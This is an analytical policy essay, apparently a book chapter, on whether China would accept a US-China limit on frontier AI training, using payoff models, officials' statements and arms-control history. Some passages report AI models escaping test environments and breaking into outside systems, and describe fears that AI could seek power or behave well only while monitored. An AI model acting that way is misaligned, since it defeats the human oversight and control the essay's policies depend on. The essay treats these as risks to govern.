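Nobody yet knows how useful larger AI models would be in war. China could therefore refuse a limit so that it can still build a decisive weapon if one turns out to be possible. It could also accept a limit to prevent the United States from building such a weapon first. The choice depends mostly on which country China's leaders expect to win the race. The danger of AI escaping human control is another reason to accept a limit, because it threatens the winner of a race as well as the loser. Chinese authorities call this danger real, but they have responded with rules for building and running AI and have not proposed a halt to training larger models.

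### Keeping the option open or buying insurance

A government that does not know what a weapon can do cannot easily judge what it would lose by giving it up, so it may want to decide later. Economists call the value of being able to wait option value. A country that keeps training larger models can stop if they prove useless, but one that has broken up its research teams and let its chips grow old may be unable to catch up if the models prove decisive. This is a reason to demand more in return for giving up an unknown weapon than a known one.

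But the rival has the same option, and a limit takes it away from both. Suppose there is an even chance that larger models add little to military power and an even chance that they are decisive. If they add little, China is equally safe with or without a limit. If they are decisive, the first country to build them gains 100 and the other loses 100. Let f be the chance that China is first. Without a limit, China can expect

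½ × [100f − 100(1 − f)] = 100f − 50

If both countries keep a limit, China can expect zero. In the formula for joining, half of 100f is M, the military capability China gives up, and half of 100(1 − f) is part of D, the value of American restraint.

| China's chance of being first | M | D | Expected result of racing | China's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 10 | +30 | Race |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 0 | Either |
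| 20% | 10 | 40 | −30 | Accept the limit |

The chance that AI matters at all does not affect either side's choice here. If it fell from 50% to 10%, every figure in the middle columns would shrink to a fifth, but the favourite would still race and the underdog would still want a limit.

When China wants the limit in this example, the United States does not. They can agree only if each fears defeat more than it values victory. If defeat is worth −200 and victory is still worth 100, a country prefers the limit whenever its chance of being first is below two thirds, so both would sign if the race were close.

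Both sides would also have to sign early, before they know how much AI adds to military power. If they wait two years and it turns out to add little, they will hardly need a treaty, but if it turns out to be decisive, the leading country will know what it would be giving up and will probably refuse. A country that expects to be behind should therefore want to settle while both sides are still uncertain.

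A treaty can also preserve part of China's option to develop frontier AI later. China could resume fairly quickly after a five-year limit that kept its chips in monitored buildings and its engineers employed, but not after decades of banned research. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, had objected to a permanent ban because nobody had enough experience with such weapons to renounce them for good. By the time governments met again in 1907, aircraft looked more promising, and France and Germany were among the powers that did not sign the renewal.

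### Nuclear tests and germ weapons

China's weapons scientists could estimate fairly well what the country would lose under the test ban, because they had past test results and knew which warheads they still wanted. The army and the foreign ministry were therefore arguing about a known kind of loss. No Chinese laboratory can give the leadership a similar estimate of what China would lose by forgoing a model ten times larger than any the laboratory has trained.

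Governments gave up biological weapons partly because they saw little military value in them. President Nixon renounced the American programme in 1969 after an official review found that it had limited military use. Germs act slowly, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and a country with nuclear weapons does not need them to deter an attack. The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history.

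### What security officials say AI is worth

Few Chinese officials now describe AI as a weapon of limited use. In September 2026 the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. He wrote that AI had become a new arena of rivalry between the great powers (English version by Cowhig, 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*) and that it "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" (quoted in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*).

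His main example was the US-Israeli war with Iran, in which he said AI-directed strikes had moved the technology from a supporting role to a key one. In *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea*, Dima (2026) summarizes Chen's article as saying that the country whose algorithms find targets more accurately can take the initiative in battle. Chen also called two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not claim anyone had used them against China.

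For a training limit, the cyber example matters more than the strikes on Iran do. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage can be small and specialised, and the MIRI draft would not restrict it. The most capable general models are good at finding unknown flaws in other people's software, so a limit would slow further progress in this area. But both models that worry Chen are American. Stopping their successors would protect Chinese networks, though it would also deny China the same tools. Chen's article therefore supports high values for both M and D, but does not show which is higher.

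Chen concluded instead that China should make its own key technologies, including the advanced chips used for training, and he did not mention a threat to human existence or a need to slow down, according to an Agence France-Presse report in the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted in Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*, reads Chen's article as a message to foreign governments that China will never trade political security or control of its data for a safety agreement. That reading may go too far, because Chen was not writing about a treaty. As security minister, he also has an interest in describing threats that call for a stronger security ministry.

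Fu Xiaoqiang made a similar case in November on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper. He heads the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the state security think tank where Liu Chong works. He wrote that security competition is moving from equipment to algorithms and that officials should prepare for the worst. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) lists his proposals, which include less dependence on foreign technology, stocks of strategic materials and a national AI network to detect threats. He also wants faster domestic lawmaking on AI. These are sensible steps for a government that is keeping its options open, and none requires American cooperation.

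### Doubts about intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers use the term "intelligentized" warfare for a future in which AI is used throughout planning, command and weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described it as on the horizon. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese armed forces, reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some of these writers expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. If they are right, an army without advanced AI could hardly fight one that had it.

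Other Chinese experts doubt that their own forces are ready. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found worries about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not understand well enough to trust. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own. Most of the articles predate today's leading models, which may have solved some of these problems but do not make radio links harder to jam.

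These doubts suggest that China would lose less under a short limit, since its forces could not use the best models immediately. If American forces can turn models into fighting power faster, American restraint also becomes more valuable to China. But an officer who thinks the army lacks data is more likely to ask for data than for a treaty, and some Chinese military strategists distrust treaties altogether. McGuire reports in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that leading strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington helped cause the Soviet Union's decline.

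Some also worry that military AI could start a war. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a United Nations meeting in June 2026 that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation. Such concerns have led to pledges about human control of weapons, but these pledges do not limit how capable the models become.

Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong argues that China should stay roughly level with the United States and not try to crush it, according to Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*. A mutual limit could serve that aim, but Huang wants China to achieve it by keeping pace in the most urgent areas. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, writes in her introduction to Di's *China's AI Strategy* that the leadership prefers adoption to an expensive bet on superintelligence. Chinese companies are making part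 of that bet anyway. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, one of the leading developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The leadership can therefore keep open the option of pursuing superintelligence without committing itself to it.

### What Xi and *Qiushi* said about losing control

At the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI's rapid advance made it necessary to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and keep AI under human control. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and a global framework based on consensus. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes these lines as evidence that Beijing would cooperate, but MIRI wants a treaty and has chosen the most encouraging passages.

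In his speech, Xi made four main proposals, on open innovation, awareness of risk, exchange between civilisations and better global governance. None was a limit on training. He also asked how people should live with machines once machines begin to think. Ai and Zhu (2026) quote that question in *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展*, an article in the Party newspaper Guangming Daily, and then discuss how poorer countries can get access to AI.

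*Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, used stronger words in a mid-November article, an extract of which it published on 27 November as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). The extract warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI keeps improving itself and soon far surpasses people. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

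Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely to mean a burst of progress. The extract gives some support to the stronger reading, because it also describes advanced AI agents as showing signs of continuing self-evolution. The idea was not new in China. Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper in 2021 on self-improving AI and an intelligence explosion, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

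But the warning is one sentence in a long list of problems that includes faked recordings of politicians, attacks on power grids and the gap between rich and poor countries. The article does not propose a slowdown, and some readers see it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. It shows that a writer can discuss human extinction in the Party's leading journal, but it is much weaker evidence that the leadership would make sacrifices to prevent it.

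### A danger that officials expect to manage

Chinese regulators addressed loss of control well before *Qiushi* did. A safety framework issued under the internet regulator in September 2024 said future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. A revised version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Even so, policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Rules from May 2026 tell developers to improve their ability to block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents, and the government is drafting a compulsory safety standard for them.

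Chinese experts who worry about losing control of AI tend to propose limits on what it may do rather than on its size. Fang Binxing, a prominent internet security engineer, argued in November that an agent can be dangerous without being conscious, because it may treat human intervention as an obstacle to its goal. He would let AI improve itself but not approve its own evolution, according to Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026). Such a rule would restrict some development methods but still allow larger models.

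Fan Yaolin (2026), in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能*, comes closer to proposing a limit. Fan, a researcher at a centre under the industry ministry, thinks that people who chase higher scores and people who call for a pause are both wrong to argue about how capable AI should be. He would first ask whether anyone can observe the system, trace its actions and constrain it. He doubts that developers can build a powerful model and add safeguards later, since a model that detects monitoring may behave well only while it is being monitored. If nobody could meet his conditions, the most capable models would stay off the market, though companies could still train them.

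China has held back AI releases before, in 2023, when companies delayed their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules. Beijing alone decided on that delay and could end it at any time, whereas a treaty would give other governments a say.

R, the value of lower shared danger, counts only the danger that a treaty would remove beyond what China's own rules already remove. If officials trust their standards and monitoring, R is small even when their concern is sincere. But Chinese rules do not bind American companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Zhong Yan's commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), blamed Washington's market-first approach. Someone who believes that has good reason to want a binding limit on American training.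 The commentary asks leading companies to be prudent and install guardrails, and insists that refusing to develop AI is never the answer. State media have treated American calls for a slowdown as a way to protect American dominance.

The earlier example can show how much fear it would take to change the favourite's mind. Give China an 80% chance of being first and return the gain and loss to 100 each. Now suppose that if AI is decisive, there is a chance d that whoever builds it loses control, which costs both countries 200. China prefers the limit when

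200d > 60(1 − d)

or when d is above about 23%. Zhong Yan cites an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, of 10 to 20% for a complete loss of control, which would fall just short. If the disaster cost 2,000, a chance of 3% would be enough. Chinese leaders who take *Qiushi*'s words about human survival literally should therefore want a limit even if they expect to win. They can avoid this conclusion if they believe that good regulation brings d close to zero, which is roughly what their policies imply.

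### Whether China needs a missile crisis

McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the White House under President Biden, argues that China is unlikely to put global safety ahead of catching up in AI because its leaders have never experienced anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. In his account, American and Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing substantive until that crisis, in 1962, made both sides feel viscerally responsible for preventing catastrophe. Nine months later they agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban.

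The United States and the Soviet Union had begun to agree on limits before the Cuban missile crisis. They paused nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, and in 1959 they signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions on that continent. The agreements they reached in 1963, after the crisis, put few limits on their weapons programs. The hotline limited no weapons, and the partial test ban allowed underground tests, which both countries went on to conduct in large numbers. They did not cap their long-range missiles until 1972. If an AI crisis had the same effect, it would probably lead to something like the incident channel that Washington and Beijing have already planned, and a training limit might take another decade.

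China has also had a nuclear crisis. After Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969, Moscow hinted at a nuclear strike, and Chinese leaders left Beijing that October for fear of an attack. The two governments began border talks, but China sought protection through shelters, a continued nuclear buildup and closer ties with the United States rather than through arms control. It signed the chemical weapons ban and the CTBT in the 1990s without a comparable crisis to prompt it. A missile crisis is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for Chinese restraint, though McGuire may still be right that one would help with a limit that would require China to give up so much.

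The AI incidents of 2026 have so far been too mild and too foreign to have that effect. The break-in at Hugging Face put no leader's life at risk. It was also an American company's failure, so Chinese commentators could treat it as proof that their own approach was better. In August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the restrictions of a British government test environment, which is harder to blame on the United States. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack outside systems. The incidents have clearly made officials more alert, but so far they have asked only for better supervision.

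A disaster inside China might change more. A New York Times opinion article in November predicted that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* dismissed this as fiction and said that China was already keeping AI secure and controllable. The prediction is plausible, given how readily Beijing delayed chatbots in 2023, but China could clamp down at home without accepting a treaty. After Covid-19 spread from Wuhan, China imposed severe controls at home and rejected a World Health Organization plan for a second investigation into the virus's origins. An AI accident that embarrassed the Party could likewise make it stricter with Chinese companies and less willing to admit foreign inspectors.

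An accident would be most likely to produce an agreement if it frightened both governments at once and neither could blame the other. Even then, they would have to talk while it was happening. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on the military crisis line. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University cited by The Straits Times, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to American officials until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days.

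## Accepting a limit from second place

A halt to frontier training would stop the United States from extending its lead, but it would also stop China from closing the gap. Whether China gains depends on how the gap would change without a halt. Suppose China is seven months behind. If its leaders expect to narrow the gap to three months without a halt, accepting one would leave China four months further behind than they expect it to be otherwise. If they expect the gap to grow to two years, a halt would keep China 17 months closer.

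The racing example in the previous chapter assumed that a limit would leave the two countries level. Suppose instead that the limit freezes an American lead worth 15 to the United States and −15 to China. Racing is still worth 100f − 50 to China, where f is its chance of being first, so China now prefers the limit only if f is below 35%, rather than 50%. The United States becomes more willing to sign, because it keeps its lead. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. That may be right about restraint in general, but either state could still reject a particular limit because of the gap it leaves between them.

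### How far behind China is

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, by Epoch AI's count. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months, because Epoch dates models by their public release and American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months before that. Chinese state media prefer to cite the gap in performance. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), relaying a Global Times report, puts that gap at only 2.7%, based on Stanford University's AI Index. Both figures can be right, since a small difference in test scores may take months to close.

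China is advancing quickly in AI partly because its companies follow American ones closely. They can copy the American companies' proven methods, and they can use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The US government accuses half a dozen Chinese companies of using distillation without permission, and the Chinese government calls the accusations unfounded, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

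The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. It thinks this alone should put China about 13 months behind, but that distillation makes up about half of that lag.

Estimates of the gap in computing power vary mostly because they count different things. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares all the AI computing in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, and projects that the United States will have six or seven times as much in 2027. McGuire counts only what China makes for itself, and expected China to produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. In official Chinese figures, the United States has only about twice China's capacity, but those figures cover computing of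 every kind.

Most of these sources have something to gain from their numbers. McGuire wants tighter export controls, and his case depends on a gap that Washington can widen. IFP has also argued against selling China advanced chips. Chinese state media benefit from reporting a narrow gap because it makes the controls look futile. ChinaTalk's article argues that the United States could slow down without a treaty, which is easier to defend if China depends heavily on American work. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American AI companies have used the fear of losing to China to seek lighter regulation and military contracts. A gap of seven to nine months fits most of the evidence, but no neutral party has measured it.

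Whether the gap in computing power is growing or shrinking matters more to Beijing's decision than its size. In Rhodium's scenarios, if Washington keeps selling China access to American chips, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power falls to 5 to 1 by 2030, or to 3 to 1 if China's chip factories expand successfully. Under strict controls, the ratio doubles to 12 to 1 in 2027, then by 2030 rises to 17 to 1 if the factories do poorly or falls to 5 to 1 if they do well. Chinese leaders who trust their factories will therefore expect to gain ground under either American policy and will see little reason to freeze the gap now.

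China's leaders might think differently if AI could soon build its own successors without human help. Rhodium says the fundamental question is whether this would give the front-runner a decisive lead or take effect gradually. If the lead would be decisive, Chinese factories that mature in 2030 may come too late.

### The complaint from Beijing

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American company Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. The next day Global Times, a nationalist Communist Party newspaper, called the idea a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. On 14 September the state-run China Daily compared the three men's companies to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list, and described the idea as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance.

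Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, was more careful. CNA quotes him warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and calling for open and inclusive development. He neither accepted nor rejected a limit in these remarks.

The newspapers had a fair point about Amodei's essay. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Amodei also urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", withhold advanced chips from China and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Under that plan, American companies could slow down and still keep a comfortable lead while Washington held China back.

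Some Chinese critics doubt that the slowdown would happen. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Sputnik, said that each company wants the others to slow down but none will do so itself. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after their models broke into other organisations' systems, but the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that they largely resumed it once they had strengthened their safeguards.

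None of this amounts to refusing a mutual limit. China Daily also complained that a global safety framework without China is not global, which sounds more like a demand to be included. Around the start of September, the state broadcaster CCTV had published two principles for AI talks with Washington: negotiators should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States should first prove that any rules bind its own companies. China could use either principle to stall, since it can always dispute what counts as a genuine threat. But a limit that applied equally to both countries could satisfy the two principles.

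### Which limits would lock in the American lead

| Limit | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|
| American firms slow down while chip controls on China tighten | It stays or widens |
| Each country stops at its present level | It stays at about seven months |
| Both countries halve their speed | The difference in ability stays, but takes twice as long to make up |
| Each country keeps only its present stock of AI chips | The American advantage in computing stays at roughly six to one |
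| Both countries have the same ceiling on chips, at America's present level | China can catch up in computing |
| Nobody may go beyond today's best American model | China can catch up, and then both stop |
| The two countries run one joint laboratory | It disappears at the frontier |

The Chinese objection is right about freezes and slowdowns, which preserve the American lead, but wrong about equal ceilings, which let China close it. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) went furthest in this direction by proposing that both governments back a single laboratory. Equal ceilings would require much more of Washington, which would have to stop advancing while China caught up. Negotiators would also need a way to measure today's best American model, and two countries would end up with AI at a level that already worries safety researchers.

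The MIRI draft mixes the two types. Its ceiling is the same for everyone, but American companies would start with better models because both countries could keep the ones they have, possibly including unreleased ones. Retiring every model above the ceiling would remove this advantage, but businesses in both countries would lose tools they already use.

The draft also lets countries add chips in monitored buildings, which could help China. If Rhodium is right that the American lead in computing power may fall to three or five to one by 2030, China would end a training pause of several years closer to the United States than it began. Beijing might therefore accept a temporary freeze on models if its chip factories could keep growing.

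Japan accepted second place for a time when it was a rising power. In 1922 it agreed to a battleship fleet three fifths the size of the American or the British one. It could not afford to outbuild the United States, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. China was also far behind when it signed the CTBT, but that treaty placed the same restrictions on every country, while the 1922 treaty explicitly gave Japan a lower limit.

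### How long a pause could hold

If the two countries did agree to stop, each would need time to react if the other secretly restarted. The response window is the time between a secret breach and the point at which the violator's advantage becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models how this window changes during a pause. The paper's leader and follower are generic, but the follower looks much like China.

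The follower in the model advances in two ways, through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already worked out. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. In the simplest version, the follower catches a leader that has stopped completely in

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months, where G is the gap, δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month and a is the speed of the follower's own research. The ratio δG/a compares the two sources of progress. A follower that is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up must have a ratio of about 3.9, which means that diffusion supplies about 80% of its progress. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, gives 81%. The six and 12 months are judgments that he took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so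 the 81% is a consequence of those guesses and not a measurement.

A leader that stops can therefore stay ahead for a year, twice as long as its lead suggests. This gives the follower a reason not to sign. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% in a race to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, and to 27% if both pause. These figures depend on the assumptions that the risk is very high and that whoever finishes first can end the danger from both programmes. But if they are roughly right and the United States would pause for a year anyway, China could get nearly all the safety benefit without pausing itself.

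Longer pauses need both countries to take part, and they become harder to keep as they go on. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause, so a follower that cheats later has more computing power to use. It would need 12 months to catch the leader if it started cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two.

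Gan then asks when both governments would still choose to comply. In his example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, an open race is worth 1, and a secret restart that goes unanswered is worth 3.2. A cheater caught in time ends up in the race, so cheating stops paying when the chance of being caught in time is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1) ≈ 32%

Keeping the chance at 32% takes more intensive monitoring as the window shrinks. But each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, the spending reaches this limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is down to 6.9 months.

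| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in an open race, not half | 10.8 |
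| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could hold until almost the end of the 36-month pause that Gan considers. By then, the leader would soon restart anyway.

The dates mean little because the payoffs behind them are illustrative, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. His monitoring cost covers only resources, not the security risks of transparency. Including those risks would raise the cost and make the last date earlier. Even before that date, the countries could still race, because each will race if it expects the other to.

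Gan also treats overtaking the halted leader as a decisive win, although in his simulation a leader that restarts on schedule at month 36 still reaches the final milestone first. So a country gains from cheating only if it can use a temporary lead, for instance in a cyberattack.

The directions of change are more useful. Gan's window shrinks because chips keep accumulating, so a cap on total computing power would largely stop it from shrinking. But such a cap would cost China's economy more in the short run than any other limit. The table also suggests that China's interest in catching up conflicts with making an agreement last, since a follower with more chips needs closer watching.

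### Widening the gap first

McGuire proposes widening the American lead in AI so that China will want a limit. He argues that Washington could extend that lead from eight months to 18 or 24 by closing the loopholes in its export controls that let Chinese companies rent American chips abroad, smuggle them through other countries or buy some of them legally. Once China saw a wide and growing gap, he thinks, it would value even modest constraints on American AI. He also thinks it would comply, because it would fear that superior American models would help Washington detect and punish a breach.

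Washington has begun to move this way. In November 2026, shortly before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, it issued a rule against overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*.

McGuire's plan depends on the controls working, and the evidence that they would is mixed. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds only 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Beijing can also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American makers of missiles and drones need.

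Even if the gap did widen, China might not respond by negotiating. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls mentioning the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". Someone who believes that would probably respond to greater pressure by spending more on chip factories.

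It is also unclear why the United States would still want a deal. A country two years ahead has little reason to fear its rival, and it would lose a lot by stopping. In the racing example, the likely winner prefers to race unless it thinks AI could escape everyone's control. McGuire's plan therefore works only if American leaders worry enough about that danger to give up a lead they have just spent years widening.

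Pressure would not solve the problem of inspection either. McGuire says any agreement signed today would be impossible to verify, which is a stronger claim than the technical papers support. If he is right, a wider American lead would help with verification only as far as better American models could find hidden Chinese data centres. A wider lead would give inspectors more time, because China would take longer to catch up. But it would also make the agreement worth less to China, and Gan finds that a follower with a smaller share of control has more reason to cheat.

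### Threatening to throttle

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, start from the opposite view of what China would accept. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they write that China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

A conditional threat differs from maximum pressure because China can avoid the harm by agreeing. In the formula for joining, avoiding that harm counts as a benefit of signing. But the threat doesn't reduce the growth, military power or secrets that China would give up, so it has to be large. Beijing would also need to believe that Washington would carry out the threat if China refused and stop the throttling once China signed.

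Washington has restricted its most powerful AI chips since 2022, so threatening to restrict only AI chips would add little. It could still restrict rented computing, older chips and some chipmaking equipment, though the November rule already covers part of that. Washington could also offer to lift some existing restrictions in exchange for a limit, which would work better than threatening to add more.

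If the United States restricted trade more widely, it could do much more damage, but both countries would suffer. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, puts the cost of a sharp decoupling at more than $1 trillion in lost American sales over a decade. According to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, American farmers missed out on billions of dollars of soybean sales to China during the 2025 trade dispute, while South American suppliers stepped in. According to GZERO Media, China's retaliation in that dispute was effective and Trump backed down. Chinese leaders who remember this may doubt that he or a successor would hold out longer in a dispute over AI training.

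Threats could still work if Americans came to fear frontier AI more than a trade war. The United States would then be truly willing to accept the economic losses of a trade war, and that willingness would also show Beijing that Washington meant to restrain itself. Without that fear, Beijing would probably see the demand for a mutual limit as another trade weapon.

### Chips in return for restraint

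The United States could also offer China chips in return for accepting a limit. It has traded technology for Chinese restraint before, over missiles and civilian nuclear power, and computing power is what China's AI industry lacks most. More chips would let Chinese factories and hospitals run existing models cheaply while companies stopped training larger ones, which would offset part of the limit's economic cost. American suppliers could deliver the chips directly to monitored data centres and stop deliveries if China broke the limit, so China would lose more if it were caught.

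But Beijing may not want the chips. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) makes this argument about the Trump administration's decision to sell more of them, and adds that America got little in return. By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but Beijing told its companies to pause their orders, according to *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches that relays Reuters reporting. The approved total of about 750,000 chips would equal two thirds of the frontier chips that Epoch attributes to China.

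Yet Chinese companies work hard to smuggle and rent American chips, and the same blog reports that Beijing has asked for looser controls and for access to the fast memory that AI chips need. China probably wants American technology without depending on it, which complicates what Washington could offer in return for a limit. Rented computing is the safest offer for Washington because it could be cut off in a day, but that also makes it among the least attractive to Beijing. Memory and chipmaking tools would help China build its own industry, but Washington could not take back what China had learned from them.

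Washington has also been selling access to chips that it might have used in bargaining with China. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how, in August 2025, the US government let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue. It didn't ask for any restraint in how China used the chips. The politics have since become harder, and GZERO Media expects Congress to add further controls.

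McGuire objects that chips would help China catch up, after which it would have less reason to hold back. Gan's model partly supports this. In the model, a follower six months behind would take 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, but only 4.4 months if it had the leader's computing power. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Slowing the connections between groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, would reduce the problem, as would delivering the chips in small instalments.

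Trading chips for restraint seems the most likely of the three approaches to get China to sign, because it addresses both the economic cost and the fear of permanent second place. But it would require the strictest inspections, which China may find harder to accept than the limit itself.

### Would Beijing believe Washington?

China would gain from American restraint only if the restraint lasted. Return to the racing example with equal gains and losses, and let r be the chance, as China sees it, that the United States keeps the limit. If it does, the result is zero. If it breaks out while China complies, it wins whenever AI turns out to be decisive, which costs China 50 on average. China then prefers the limit when

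−50(1 − r) > 100f − 50

which simplifies to r > 2f. If China gives itself a 20% chance of winning the race, it needs to be only 40% confident in Washington. At a 40% chance of winning, it needs 80%. So the closer China thinks it is, the more it has to trust the United States.

The American record gives China reasons to doubt that the United States would keep an agreement. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted missile defences since 1972, and it left six months later. He wanted to build defences that the treaty banned, and did not cite a Russian breach as his reason for leaving. In 2019 President Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 ban on a class of land-based missiles. The United States had a better reason for leaving this treaty, since it accused Russia of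 deploying a banned missile and its NATO allies agreed. But American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles.

Both treaties allowed withdrawal on six months' notice, so neither exit was secret cheating. But for an AI limit, lawful withdrawal could be almost as damaging. A country with several times China's computing power could restart training when the notice period ended and quickly extend its lead. Bush left the missile treaty without a Senate vote, so even a ratified AI treaty might not bind the next president. Yet the United States has kept its moratorium on nuclear tests since 1992, although its Senate rejected the test ban, so American restraint can survive changes of government when resuming would bring little benefit.

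American officials have said little in 2026 to suggest that they see AI this way. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump said five days later that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, describes the United States as "publicly committed to winning a race". Politicians can change their minds, and Bessent's objection would no longer apply if China agreed to pause. But given these statements, a Chinese official who proposed stopping would struggle to win support at home.

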